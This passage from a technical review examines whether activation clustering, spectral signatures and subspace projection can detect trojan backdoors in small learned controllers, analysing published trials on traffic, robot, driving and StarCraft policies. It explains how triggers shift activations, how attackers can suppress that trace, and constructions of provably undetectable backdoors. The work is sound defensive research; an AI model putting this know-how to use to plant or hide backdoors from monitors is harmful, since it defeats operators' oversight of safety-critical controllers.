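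Correlation also makes chance clusters more likely. One long disturbance can add hundreds of nearly identical samples, forming a small, tight cluster that the size rule would flag as poison. A significance test that assumes independent samples, as SigClust does, will overstate the evidence that such a cluster is real. Keeping only every twentieth sample would reduce the correlation but leave about five triggered samples among 500. It may be more useful to keep the whole log and count the separate periods a suspicious cluster comes from, since an engineer can then check each one against the plant's records.

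### What a fixed dataset offers

A defender with a fixed dataset can examine everything the network learned from, try several grouping rules on the same samples, and delete suspicious ones and retrain without collecting new data. In online training, though, the policy keeps changing, so activations saved at different times come from different networks, and the defender has to feed every old state through the final network to make them comparable. Poisoned samples can also be much rarer. At the 0.025 per cent poisoning rate in *TrojDRL*, pooled k-means would need a shift of about 50 clean standard deviations, compared with 2.7 at the 10 per cent that Gong and colleagues used.

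Gong and colleagues also suggest that dataset owners publish a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the data. Users can then check that they have downloaded the original. The check detects tampering after publication, but not poison already in the data when the owner calculated the hash.

A policy trained on a clean dataset can still contain a backdoor. In *TrojanTO*, the attacker adds one to a finished model by training it further on ten recorded runs, equivalent to about 0.3 per cent of an average dataset in the study. The original dataset therefore contains no triggered samples for a grouping rule to find.

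## Do small networks leave a separable trace?

Clustering and spectral signatures need triggered activations to lie far from clean ones. If a controller has a linear output layer, different actions require different activations, so there is always some distance between the two. That distance is usually much smaller than these methods need. Any further trace has to lie in directions that the output layer ignores, and several features of small controllers limit what those directions contain.

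### The shift that the output layer forces

Let h be the penultimate activations, so that the action is a = w·h + c. If a trigger moves the average action by Δa, it must move the average activations by a vector Δh with w·Δh = Δa. The part of Δh along w has length |Δa|/‖w‖, so Δh is at least that long.

Clean activations also vary along w. A clean sample lies (a − ā)/‖w‖ from the clean mean in this direction, where ā is the average clean action, so the clean standard deviation along w is σₐ/‖w‖, where σₐ is the standard deviation of the clean actions. Dividing the shift by this spread removes ‖w‖:

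forced separation = |Δa| / σₐ

The result depends only on the actions, not on the network's width, depth or training. The table shows it for actions between −1 and 1 that average zero, when the trigger forces the action to 1.

| Clean actions | Standard deviation | Forced separation |
|---|---|---|
| Always −1 or 1, equally often | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Mostly small corrections | 0.20 | 5 |
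| Almost constant | 0.05 | 20 |

If the stirred-tank reactor's cooling water temperature is uniformly distributed between 295 and 302 kelvin, its standard deviation is 2.02 kelvin. The attacker's value of 302 kelvin is 3.5 kelvin above the mean, which is the same 1.7 standard deviations.

The activations for an individual state can move further than this. A trigger that changes an action of −1 to 1 moves them by 3.5 standard deviations. But they end up only 1.7 standard deviations from the clean mean, among the activations of clean samples that also call for an action of 1.

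At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, k-means needs a separation of about 8 standard deviations and spectral signatures about 10. These standard deviations are measured along the direction in which clean activations vary most, so they are at least as large as the standard deviation along w. For uniform actions, the forced shift is therefore less than a quarter of the separation either method needs.

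A regulator that barely moves its valve easily passes both thresholds, but a defender would not need its activations to find the trojan. The position along w is the action on a different scale, so a plot of the actions would show the same outlier.

### Several actions and squashed outputs

With several action components, the forced separation becomes

√(Δaᵀ Σₐ⁻¹ Δa)

where Δa is now a vector and Σₐ is the covariance matrix of the clean actions. If n components are independent and uniform, and the trigger drives all of them to their limits, this is 1.7√n. A robot with six joint torques would reach 4.2, and it would take 22 components to reach 8. Correlated actions can give much larger values. If two wheels have a correlation of 0.99 and a trigger drives them at full speed in opposite directions, the separation is about 24. Again, a plot of one wheel's command against the other's would reveal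 it.

Many controllers squash their output to keep it within limits, for example with a = tanh(u), where u = w·h + c. The forced shift then applies to u instead of a. If the clean actions are uniform between −1 and 1, u has a standard deviation of 0.91. An action of 0.99 needs u = 2.65, which is 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, and an action of 0.999 needs 4.2 standard deviations. To force a separation of 8 standard deviations, the attacker would have to choose a target action within a millionth of the limit.

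Squashing can also hide a trace. Values of 3 and 10 for u give actions of 0.995 and 1.000, which look alike in a log, although the two values of u are nearly eight clean standard deviations apart. Clipping has the same effect, because outputs of 1 and 5 both become 1. A defender with access to the network should therefore record u as well as the action.

### Few inputs, few directions

A small controller may not be able to fill the 63 directions in a 64-neuron layer that don't affect the output. The reactor policy receives three numbers, so its possible activations form a surface of at most three dimensions within the 64-dimensional space. The surface can curve into more than three directions, but the activations from a triggered state made of ordinary readings lie on the same surface as those from clean states.

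The network is also continuous, so it maps similar states to similar activations. To separate triggered states from their neighbours, it has to change steeply between them. If the policy outputs −1 for a state on one side of the trigger's boundary and 1 for a state 0.1 units away on the other side, its slope must reach at least 20 somewhere between them.

Controllers with more sensors may also have few independent inputs. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many independent ways the states and actions of five simulated robots vary. It compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which tend to be closer together when the data varies in more independent ways.

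| Robot | Sensor readings | Estimated dimension of states | Action components | Estimated dimension of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Reacher | 11 | 3.7 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Hopper | 11 | 4.4 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Halfcheetah | 17 | 6.6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Ant | 111 | 7.8 | 8 | 7.4 |

The 111 readings of the Ant robot vary in only about eight independent ways, roughly the number of components in its action. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that, under certain conditions, the states a two-layer policy can reach during training form a surface whose dimension is of the same order as the number of action components.

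Low-dimensional activations also limit how far a trigger can stand out. Suppose each of N neurons outputs a value between −1 and 1, as hyperbolic-tangent neurons do. Let v be the average clean variance of a neuron, and suppose the clean activations vary in r directions. The total variance is Nv, so the variance σ² in the widest direction is at least Nv/r. No activation vector can lie more than 2√N from the clean mean, so for a shift of length Δ

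Δ/σ ≤ 2√N / √(Nv/r) = 2√(r/v)

A wider layer does not raise the limit, because the number of neurons cancels out. If each neuron has a clean standard deviation of 0.5 and the activations vary in three directions, the limit is 6.9, below the 8 that k-means needs at 1 per cent. With a clean standard deviation of 0.2, the limit rises to 17. ReLU neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so their output has no upper bound and this limit does not apply.

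The limit matters less to whitening and subspace projection, which measure a shift against the clean spread in its own direction.

### Regression collapse

Training can remove variation in the activations along directions that the output weights ignore, even when the input has many dimensions. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a regression network's last-layer activations shrink towards the directions that the output weights use. With one output, they shrink towards a line.

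Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many users add to prevent overfitting, drives this "neural regression collapse". The explanation uses a simplified model in which training can choose each sample's activations freely, and the penalty applies to the activations as well as the output weights. For a single action, let y be the target action minus its average. For given output weights w, training then chooses the h that minimises

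(w·h − y)² + λ‖h‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

h = y·w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Any part of h at right angles to w would increase the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution has none. The penultimate layer then contains only the action. The overheated tank and the cold tank both lead to 302 kelvin, so their activations would be identical, and the forced shift would be the only separation left.

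Without the penalty, the part of h in the ignored directions can take any value. Andriopoulos and colleagues proved this for the simplified model and saw the same change in real networks, where collapse appeared only when they added a little weight decay.

They found collapse in all six datasets. Three came from simulated robots (Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper), whose policies had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned from expert demonstrations. The others were two driving datasets and one of faces labelled by age. The robot policies trained for between 200,000 and 1.5 million passes through the data, so a controller trained for less time may collapse less.

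These datasets contained no triggers, and the measure of collapse could easily miss a small triggered group. It scales each activation vector to length 1, takes the squared length of the part outside the main subspace, and averages this over all samples. If 1 per cent of the samples were triggered, they could add at most 0.01 to the average, even if they lay entirely outside the subspace. A low score therefore shows that most activations lie close to the subspace, but those from rare states could still lie far from it.

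Examining an earlier layer may not avoid the problem. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained eight-layer networks on the same three robots and found that collapse often began several layers before the output. They describe a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target. A defender would have to examine a layer before the first collapsed one, but most controllers have only two hidden layers to choose from.

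However, collapse may be less common in good controllers. In the 2025 study, Andriopoulos and colleagues found that collapsed networks made larger errors on new data in all five robot tasks. These networks' activations often had fewer dimensions than the actions, too few to reproduce every action the expert used. With plenty of clean demonstrations, test error kept falling as the dimension of the activations rose. A user who picks the most accurate policy would therefore tend to get one that keeps extra information in its penultimate layer, where a trigger could leave a trace.

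Results differ for controllers that work from images. Andriopoulos and colleagues found that a controller for a simulated cheetah performed best when its activations had about as many dimensions as its actions. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) reports that encouraging a form of collapse improved imitation learning from few demonstrations.

In the simplified model, even an infinitesimal penalty empties the ignored directions, but the real networks did not collapse when weight decay was small. The theorem describes the best possible solution, which ordinary training may never reach. Dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and extra layers also produced collapse, so weight decay is not the only cause.

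All these networks learned to reproduce fixed target actions, as in imitation learning. The results apply less directly to reinforcement learning, which has no fixed target actions and often uses no weight decay.

### Dormant neurons and low feature rank

Reinforcement learning can leave part of a layer unused in other ways. A dormant neuron outputs almost the same value, usually near zero, for every state visited under the policy. The feature rank of a layer is the number of directions needed to account for nearly all the variation in its activations. It can be low even when every neuron is active, because the activations of many neurons may rise and fall together.

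Both reduce the number of directions that clean operation uses, but the effect on detection depends on whether the trigger uses the remaining directions. If 40 of 64 neurons are dormant in both clean and triggered states, only the other 24 can carry a trace. If the trigger activates one of the 40, subspace projection would easily find it, provided the safe subspace excludes that neuron's direction.

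Even then, k-means could miss the trojan. If the clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 in their widest direction and the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0 to 2, the shift is far below the 8 needed for k-means to separate triggered samples that make up 1 per cent of the data.

### Does training amplify the trigger?

Tran and colleagues argued that training amplifies a trigger's signal in classifiers with more parameters than their task requires. There is less reason to expect this in a controller, because controllers usually train with a different loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

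A common loss for a two-class network is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the network's score for the recorded label minus its score for the other label. Raising m from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005, so strengthening the signal always lowers the loss further. In imitation learning, the usual loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the recorded one. This loss is zero when the trigger produces exactly the attacker's action, and a stronger signal would overshoot that action and raise the loss.

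A squashed output falls between the two. If the attacker's target is exactly 1, tanh(u) never quite reaches it, so training keeps increasing u, though the gradient shrinks as u grows. This could produce the large hidden values of u described above.

The argument about overshooting applies only to the direction of w. The network also has to detect the trigger, and the neurons that do so may change in other directions. A small network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons might need a whole neuron to detect that two readings are high together, whereas a wider network could spread that detection over many neurons.

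Spreading the signal across more neurons would matter to someone who inspects neurons one at a time. A shift of length 2, shared equally, moves each neuron by 0.5 in a layer of 16 and by 0.125 in a layer of 256. Clustering, spectral signatures and projection use the whole activation vector, so for them the shift has length 2 in both cases. A small network would help these methods only if it produced a larger total shift or less variation among clean activations.

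Andriopoulos and colleagues (2025) used networks of several widths, but their main comparisons vary both width and weight decay, and none of their data contained triggers. Their results therefore do not show how width affects a trigger's trace.

### Spare capacity

A network can learn a backdoor only if it has capacity left over from its normal task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalise this for binary classifiers. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a model can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on normal data. They prove that a backdoor attack is possible if and only if this capacity is at least 1 for the inputs the attacker can create.

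For example, suppose a linear controller computes a = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂. If the two readings vary independently in clean operation, the clean actions determine both k₁ and k₂, so an attacker cannot choose a different action for a trigger. If the readings are always equal in clean operation, the clean actions determine only the sum k₁ + k₂, and an attacker could choose the action for states in which the readings differ. Subspace projection on the observations would remove exactly this difference.

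Nonlinear models can have spare capacity even when clean data covers every possible input. Manoj and Blum describe a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that can change sign more often than the task requires. Each extra pair of sign changes lets the function give the wrong answer at one more isolated point. A reactor policy with three inputs and thousands of weights probably has plenty of such capacity. Capacity determines whether a backdoor can exist, but not how far the backdoor moves the activations.

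This theory also implies that a backdoor becomes harder to detect with k-means as the dataset grows. For a learner that fits its training data perfectly, the number of triggered samples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. If 1,000 triggered samples are enough, they make up 1 per cent of a dataset of 100,000 and 0.01 per cent of one of 10 million. The separation that k-means needs therefore rises from 8 to 80 standard deviations.

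Manoj and Blum also propose a test that doesn't use activations. The defender trains the model to give the right answer under every change the attacker might make, and suspects poisoning if the model can't fit the data. In their trials on handwritten digits, the training loss rose with the share of poisoned data. The test requires the defender to know which changes leave the correct answer the same. That assumption is reasonable for a small mark on an image, but not for a trigger made of real temperatures and concentrations, because changes in those should change the action.

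### Deliberate suppression and undetectable backdoors

An attacker who controls training can also try to reduce the separation deliberately, by favouring networks in which triggered and clean activations look alike. If the output layer is linear, the attacker can't remove the separation entirely, because the forced shift remains as long as the trigger changes the average action. If the attacker reduced the separation to this minimum, a defender would learn nothing from the penultimate layer that the actions did not already show.

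*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main construction, the neurons compute cosines, the first layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker uses the prescribed training procedure and data but tampers with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems of finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, a regular grid of points, are hard to solve.

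The defender in this theorem has seen no triggered input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that spectral methods would fail unless they could also solve the underlying lattice problem. However, the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so a defender who could compare one triggered input with its original would learn the secret.

A method based on a shift in the mean activation might fail even when the log contains many triggered inputs. The trigger reverses the sign of every neuron's output, so if the clean activations average zero, the triggered ones do too.

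The theorem applies to classifiers, but the attacker changes only the first layer, so the argument should carry over to a linear output that gives a continuous action. Two other differences matter more for controllers. The proof relies on lattice problems that become hard as the number of inputs grows. These problems are easy with the reactor policy's three inputs, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a backdoor there would stay hidden. Most controllers also have every layer trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive further training.

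The backdoor theorem's lattice assumption still stands, although new results in November 2026 led to rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic published four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum attack on two encryption standards, but the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. A panel of cryptographers found no new attack using conventional computers and no improved quantum attack on less structured lattices. The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need no special structure.

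Anthropic and OpenAI have separately disclosed weaknesses in other cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that, according to the companies, these weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, whose main encryption and signature schemes use lattices.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for networks of ReLU neurons, which are more common in controllers. This version instead assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a large group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. The lattice results do not apply to it.

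*Limits on hiding a trigger.* An attacker who can only poison the data cannot hide a trigger this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose rule reaches the network only through the labels of its training samples. If training can learn the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and learn it too. Tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. Both the attack and the reconstruction worked when the rule was easy to learn and stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result does not cover the tampered random numbers in the cosine network, because they are not labels.

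Reconstructing a trigger is also a different task from detecting one. The defender in Kaneko's theorem already has many labelled triggered inputs, but clean rollouts contain none.

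## What happened when the methods were tried on learned controllers?

Researchers have tried activation clustering and spectral signatures on controllers for road traffic, simulated robots, a simulated car and a battle game. The methods failed more often than they worked. But all four papers that report these trials propose an attack, and the researchers ran the detectors to show that the attack could evade them, so they had little reason to make the detectors work well.

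### A traffic controller with three inputs

The controller most like the stirred-tank reactor's comes from Wang and colleagues' traffic study and drives one car among human drivers on a simulated ring road. It learns to smooth out the waves of braking that form when people drive in a circle. The policy has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and uses the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. One backdoor makes the car brake at the wrong moment and restart the waves, and another makes it accelerate into the car ahead.

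The test data held 80,000 clean samples and 800 triggered ones (about 1 per cent). For spectral signatures, Wang and colleagues separated acceleration from deceleration and plotted every sample's position along the top direction. For both backdoors, the triggered samples fell within the range of the clean ones, so the two groups can't be fully separated along that direction. This overlap doesn't determine the detection rate, because triggered samples could still be over-represented among the top 1.5 per cent that the method removes.

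For clustering, they compared silhouette scores, which were 0.74 for the clean data and 0.75 for the poisoned data, and concluded that the method could not detect the trigger. But there were too few triggered samples to change the average much. If k-means divides the clean samples as before, adding 800 triggered samples with a perfect score of 1 raises the average from 0.74 to only 0.743. Both scores are also far above the cut-off of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggested, so a defender using that rule would have called the clean data poisoned too. The cluster plots are better evidence for the conclusion, because they show triggered samples mixed in with clean ones.

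Wang and colleagues deliberately made this case hard by choosing triggers close to normal traffic. They measured closeness by the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the clean mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between readings. The distance was 15.48 for the braking backdoor's trigger and 8.8 for the crash backdoor's, while 99 per cent of clean samples fall below 26.98.

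These numbers are probably squared Mahalanobis distances. Averaged over the data used to compute the mean and covariance, the squared distance always equals the number of readings, which is three here. If 1 per cent of the samples lay more than 26.98 standard deviations from the mean, they alone would add about 7.3 to that average, which is more than the total allows. If the numbers are squared, the triggers lie 3.9 and 3.0 standard deviations from the mean, and the limit is 5.2. At a 1 per cent share, k-means needs a separation of about 8 standard deviations and spectral signatures about 10, so the network would have had to at least double the separation in its inputs for either method to work.

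The harmful action is also unremarkable. In the crash backdoor, the car accelerates at about 0.7 m/s² where the clean policy brakes at 3 m/s². Gentle acceleration is wrong only in that situation, so the output layer pushes triggered activations towards those of ordinary driving.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the controller with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the crash backdoor worked in that version too. They report no detection results for it. Comparing detection on the two versions would have been valuable, because weight decay drives regression collapse.

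### Nine training algorithms and four tasks

In a much larger trial, Gong and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of four public datasets and trained policies on each with nine offline reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn only from recorded data. Three of the tasks involve simulated robots. Hopper has 11 sensor readings, and Half-Cheetah and Walker2D have 17 each. In the fourth task, the policy keeps a simulated car in its lane using a 48 × 48 pixel colour image.

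For the robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their median values. A triggered state is therefore more typical in those readings than most clean states, and only the exact combination is rare. For the car, the trigger is a white patch covering less than 1 per cent of the image.

The table shows how well the two methods picked out the triggered samples across the nine algorithms.

| Task | Clustering, average precision | Clustering, average F1 | Clustering, median F1 | Spectral, average F1 |
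|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10.4% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5.1% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Walker2D | 18.7% | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Driving | 39.4% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

(The last spectral figure follows from the joint average of 0.34 that Gong and colleagues give for the two methods on driving.)

Because 10 per cent of the samples were triggered, a detector that flagged samples at random would have a precision of 10 per cent, and one that flagged every sample would have an F1 score of 0.18. Clustering did worse than that on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. With three of the algorithms on Half-Cheetah, its precision was exactly 10.0 per cent. The flagged cluster therefore contained the same share of triggered samples as the whole dataset, so k-means had split the data in a way unrelated to the trigger.

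Gong and colleagues let the spectral method remove 1.2 times the true number of triggered samples, which no real defender would know. Its F1 score was 0.10 on Hopper and 0.08 on Half-Cheetah, compared with 0.11 for removing the same number of samples at random.

Some of the published figures do not fit the stated rules. The spectral method flags 1.2 times as many samples as were poisoned, so its recall should always be 1.2 times its precision. But one spectral result on Walker2D has a precision of 9.6 per cent and a recall of 50.2 per cent, and another has a recall two and a half times its precision. Four of the clustering results imply that the flagged cluster held more than the permitted 35 per cent of the data. The overall pattern probably still holds, but individual figures deserve some caution.

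### What the averages hide

Almost none of the nine policies scored close to the 0.42 average for clustering on the driving task. The next table lists each policy's clustering score, its driving score without the trigger, and how much performance it lost when the trigger appeared for 20 steps. For comparison, the best clean policy scored 440 and a policy trained to fail scored −143. BC stands for behavioural cloning, or plain imitation learning.

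| Algorithm | Driving score, no trigger | Loss with trigger | Clustering F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 420 | 9% | 0.94 |
| CQL | 419 | 36% | 1.00 |
| BC | 400 | 36% | 0.68 |
| BCQ | 221 | 54% | 0 |
| TD3+BC | 49 | 32% | 0.92 |
| AWAC | 31 | 49% | 0 |
| BEAR | 22 | 53% | 0 |
| SAC | −16 | 94% | 0.11 |
| PLAS-P | −34 | 64% | 0.12 |

Clustering found every triggered sample for three of the nine policies (IQL, CQL and BC) and none for three others. All nine were trained on the same poisoned dataset, with the same trigger, images and poisoning rate, so the training algorithm must account for much of the difference.

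The three policies that drove well had an average F1 score of 0.87, and the other six averaged 0.19. One explanation is that a network has to learn to process the road image before its last hidden layer can reflect the image's contents, including the patch. TD3+BC is an exception, and nine policies are too few to be sure. Even so, a policy that never learned its task is a poor test of a detector, and the averages include several such policies. The SAC policy failed on all four tasks.

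The trigger hardly harmed the IQL policy's driving, yet clustering separated the triggered images almost perfectly. The separation must therefore have reflected the patch's presence more than a harmful response to it. A clean policy might also give such images unusual activations, because white patches do not occur on ordinary roads. Running the same images through clean policies would have shown how much of the separation came from the backdoor. Gong and colleagues did show the triggers to clean policies, but to measure performance, which fell by only 3.3 per cent on average.

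Success was rarer on the robot tasks. With CQL on Walker2D, clustering flagged 70 per cent of the triggered samples with a precision of 98.7 per cent, an F1 score of 0.82. With IQL it flagged all the triggered samples, but also nearly twice as many clean ones. So plain k-means can find a trojan's trace in the activations of a controller with only 17 inputs and a continuous output. But on Half-Cheetah, which has the same number of inputs and actions and an equally large dataset, clustering scored zero with CQL.

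A weak backdoor cannot explain the failures. Clustering scored zero on the TD3+BC policy on Hopper, even though that policy matched the best clean policy when the trigger was absent and lost 86 per cent of its performance when the trigger appeared for 20 steps.

Gong and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse, which searches for the trigger itself rather than examining clusters of activations. It identified triggers in two of the 36 policies.

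### Sensor readings and camera images

Both methods did better on average with images than with sensor readings. Gong and colleagues suggest that the white patch is easier to identify because it differs so much from the pixels around it. Vyas and colleagues still found distinct activations for a far less conspicuous trigger, the missing tile in the game Breakout, but their detector learned from clean samples instead of sorting a mixed dataset.

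Driving's advantage is less certain than the averages suggest. The median clustering score was 0.12 for driving and 0.17 for Hopper, so a typical driving policy was no easier to check than a typical Hopper policy. Driving has the higher average because four algorithms had very good results. The spectral scores differ even less, at 0.26 for driving and 0.22 for Walker2D.

The driving task also differs from the robot tasks in several ways. Its input contains 6,912 numbers instead of 11 or 17, and a network that reads images usually has extra layers to extract visual features. The driving dataset has 100,000 samples, while the robot datasets have one or two million. The car has two control outputs, and the robots have three or six. The most important difference is the kind of trigger. A fairer comparison would give the robots a trigger outside their normal range or give the car one made of ordinary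 scenery.

Subspace projection produced a clearer difference. Gong and colleagues applied Bharti and colleagues' filter to policies trained with eight of the nine algorithms, with the trigger appearing every 20 steps. Calculations from their tables show that, summed over the eight policies, the filter restored 16 per cent of the lost performance on Hopper, 21 per cent on Half-Cheetah, 12 per cent on Walker2D and 60 per cent on driving.

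The theory of the safe subspace predicts this. Clean images seldom vary the way a white patch does, so projection removes much of the patch. Median velocities are about as close to the centre of the clean data as a trigger can be, so most of the change stays inside the subspace. However, the tables do not separate the filter's effect on the trigger from its effect on normal control. A filter that removed the trigger completely but disturbed normal control would also produce a partial recovery.

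### The same robots with a transformer

Clustering detected nothing on the transformer in *TrojanTO*, which controlled the same three robots. This transformer takes a short history of states as input instead of a single state, and its backdoor had one target action, which set every motor to its upper limit.

On Half-Cheetah, spectral analysis caught every triggered sample at one threshold and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the clean ones. At the next higher threshold, it caught none. All the triggered samples must therefore have had nearly the same score, between the two thresholds, which makes sense for a fixed trigger that always leads to the same action. On Hopper, the method caught no triggered samples at any threshold, although it flagged 8 per cent of the clean ones at the lowest. On Walker2D, it caught 1 per cent of the triggered samples at the lowest threshold and flagged 32 per cent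 of the clean ones.

The Half-Cheetah result shows that a trojan can leave a strong trace in the hidden activations. But a defender without triggered samples could not know which threshold to choose, or that the same threshold was useless on the other two robots.

Subspace projection reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 33 per cent, depending on the number of directions kept and the amount of clean data. However, the filtered policies achieved only 1 to 16 per cent of a clean policy's performance, even without the trigger. The low success rate is weak evidence that projection removed the trigger, because a policy that can no longer control its robot will rarely produce the attacker's exact action either.

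Even the mildest setting, which kept ten directions, ruined the policies. On the Hopper robot, which has 11 readings, the filter discarded only one direction. *TrojanTO* attributes the damage to the safe-subspace assumption failing in continuous state spaces, where the discarded directions still carry information the controller needs.

The results from Gong and colleagues are evidence against such a general conclusion. Their filtered policies on the same robots kept 67 to 81 per cent of their normal performance while the trigger was present. Gong and colleagues may have kept more directions. Filtering may also harm a transformer more, because a transformer reads several altered states at each step.

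*TrojanTO* also tested how the trace is distributed across neurons, by measuring which ones changed most between clean and triggered inputs and removing them. With 20 per cent of the neurons removed, the backdoor still worked a third of the time, while normal performance had fallen by about half. The trigger and the ordinary control task evidently share many neurons, so a search for a few neurons that serve only the backdoor is less likely to succeed. Clustering and spectral methods do not depend on such neurons, since they look for a shared shift across the layer.

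### A backdoor that acts after a delay

The backdoors on the traffic controller and the robots respond as soon as the trigger appears. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor with a delayed response. In a StarCraft battle, eight networks each control one unit of a team, and only one network contains the backdoor. The trigger is a sequence of moves by an enemy unit over five time steps. Over the next 20 steps, the backdoored unit leaves the fight and draws its teammates into bad positions. The team's winning rate drops from 96 to 3 per cent.

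The policies are small, with layers of 64 neurons, but they are recurrent, meaning that part of the network passes information from one time step to the next. They choose among discrete actions. For the detection test, Fang and colleagues collected 28,000 clean samples and 950 triggered ones and sorted them into six groups, five for movements and one for attacks. They reduced the penultimate layer's activations to three principal components and ran k-means with two clusters. The plots show triggered samples scattered among the clean ones, and the spectral scores of both kinds have roughly the same distribution. Fang and colleagues give no precision, recall or F1 score for either method, so the size of the failure is hard to judge.

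They attribute the failure mainly to the delay between the trigger and the harmful action. In a backdoored image classifier, the trigger and the wrong label occur in the same sample, but the controller's harmful action comes after the trigger has gone.

Only a network with memory, such as a recurrent network, can carry out a delayed attack, because it must store the fact that the trigger occurred. During the 20 harmful steps, its hidden activations must differ from those of a clean run in the same situation, or its actions would be the same. The delay therefore moves this difference to later samples without removing it.

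The result then depends heavily on which samples are labelled as triggered. During the five steps of the trigger, the unit still behaves normally, so its output doesn't require any shift in the activations. The comparison should therefore use samples from the harmful period, not just those five steps. Fang and colleagues did not test a version of the backdoor without a delay, which would have shown whether the delay made any difference.

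The poisoning rate offers a simpler explanation. Triggered samples made up only 3.3 per cent of the data. At that rate, k-means needs a separation of about 4.5 clean standard deviations, and spectral signatures needs about 5.6. The harmful behaviour also involved several kinds of action, so the triggered samples were divided among the groups and may not have shifted in a common direction.

The delay does explain another of their results. BIRD, a detector built for reinforcement learning, detected only two of the nine backdoored models. It reconstructs a possible trigger and checks for an unusual drop in reward while that trigger is present. If the damage comes later, the drop has not yet happened when BIRD checks for it.

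### Is small size to blame?

Most of these controllers are small and most of the tests failed, but too much else changed between trials to tell whether the small size contributed to the failures.

| Controller | Input | Network | Output | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Wang and colleagues | 3 readings | 2 layers of 256 | continuous | speeds and gap close to normal |
| Robots, Gong and colleagues | 11 or 17 readings | library defaults | continuous | 3 readings at their medians |
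| Car, Gong and colleagues | colour image | library defaults | continuous | white patch |
| Robots, *TrojanTO* | 11 or 17 readings, with history | transformer | continuous | 3 readings at tuned values |
| Battle game, Fang and colleagues | readings on nearby units | recurrent, layers of 64 | discrete | sequence of enemy moves |

Several results suggest that size is not the main cause. The two CQL policies on Walker2D and Half-Cheetah had the same numbers of inputs and outputs, but their clustering scores were 0.82 and 0. Changing only the training algorithm raised the driving score from 0 to 1. Clustering still failed on the robots when a transformer replaced a small network. Continuous output cannot be the whole explanation either, because the battle-game policies choose from discrete actions, which let Fang and colleagues group their samples much as they would for a classifier.

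The trigger's similarity to normal inputs is a more plausible explanation for the difference in results. The clearest successes on the driving task involved a conspicuous patch, while the traffic and robot triggers consisted of near-normal or median values. But this is only a correlation across a handful of tasks, and the patch went undetected in several of the driving policies.

The poor results may be partly due to the detectors themselves. Gong and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both reduced the activations to three principal components before clustering. If a trigger shifts the activations in a separate direction, this step keeps that direction only if the shift adds more variance than the third-largest clean direction has. When 10 per cent of the samples are triggered, the shift must exceed 3.3 standard deviations of that clean direction, and when 3.3 per cent are, it must exceed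 5.6. A smaller shift is lost before k-means runs, even if the triggered samples lie far from every clean one. Robust whitening, as in *SPECTRE*, is designed for this situation, but none of the four papers tried it. The papers also report how often the detectors succeeded but not how far apart the clean and triggered activations lay, so we can't tell from their results whether the triggers left no trace or the detectors missed it.

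None of these controllers runs a power grid, a water supply, a heating system or a chemical plant. *Mind the Intention* (2026) comes close, with backdoors in forecasting models that guide the operation of power distribution networks, but the attacked model makes predictions and does not choose the control actions. Results from robots may not carry over to such plants, where detection could be easier or harder. A running robot moves through a wide range of states several times a second, while a plant near its set point hardly changes. Clean activations from the plant should therefore vary much less, so a shift of the same length would stand out more. But the plant's separate operating regimes could cause more false alarms.

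## Can a monitor that has seen only clean activations do better?

Clustering and spectral signatures have to find a few triggered states in a log of mostly clean ones, and on learned controllers they usually failed. A monitor that learns each neuron's normal range from clean rollouts has an easier task. It needs no class labels, and its threshold does not depend on how rare the trigger is. Vyas and colleagues built such a monitor after projection had failed to remove their trigger in Breakout. It caught most triggered episodes in a small grid world, but the experiment does not show whether it detected the backdoor or just an unfamiliar scene.

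### Counting neurons outside their range

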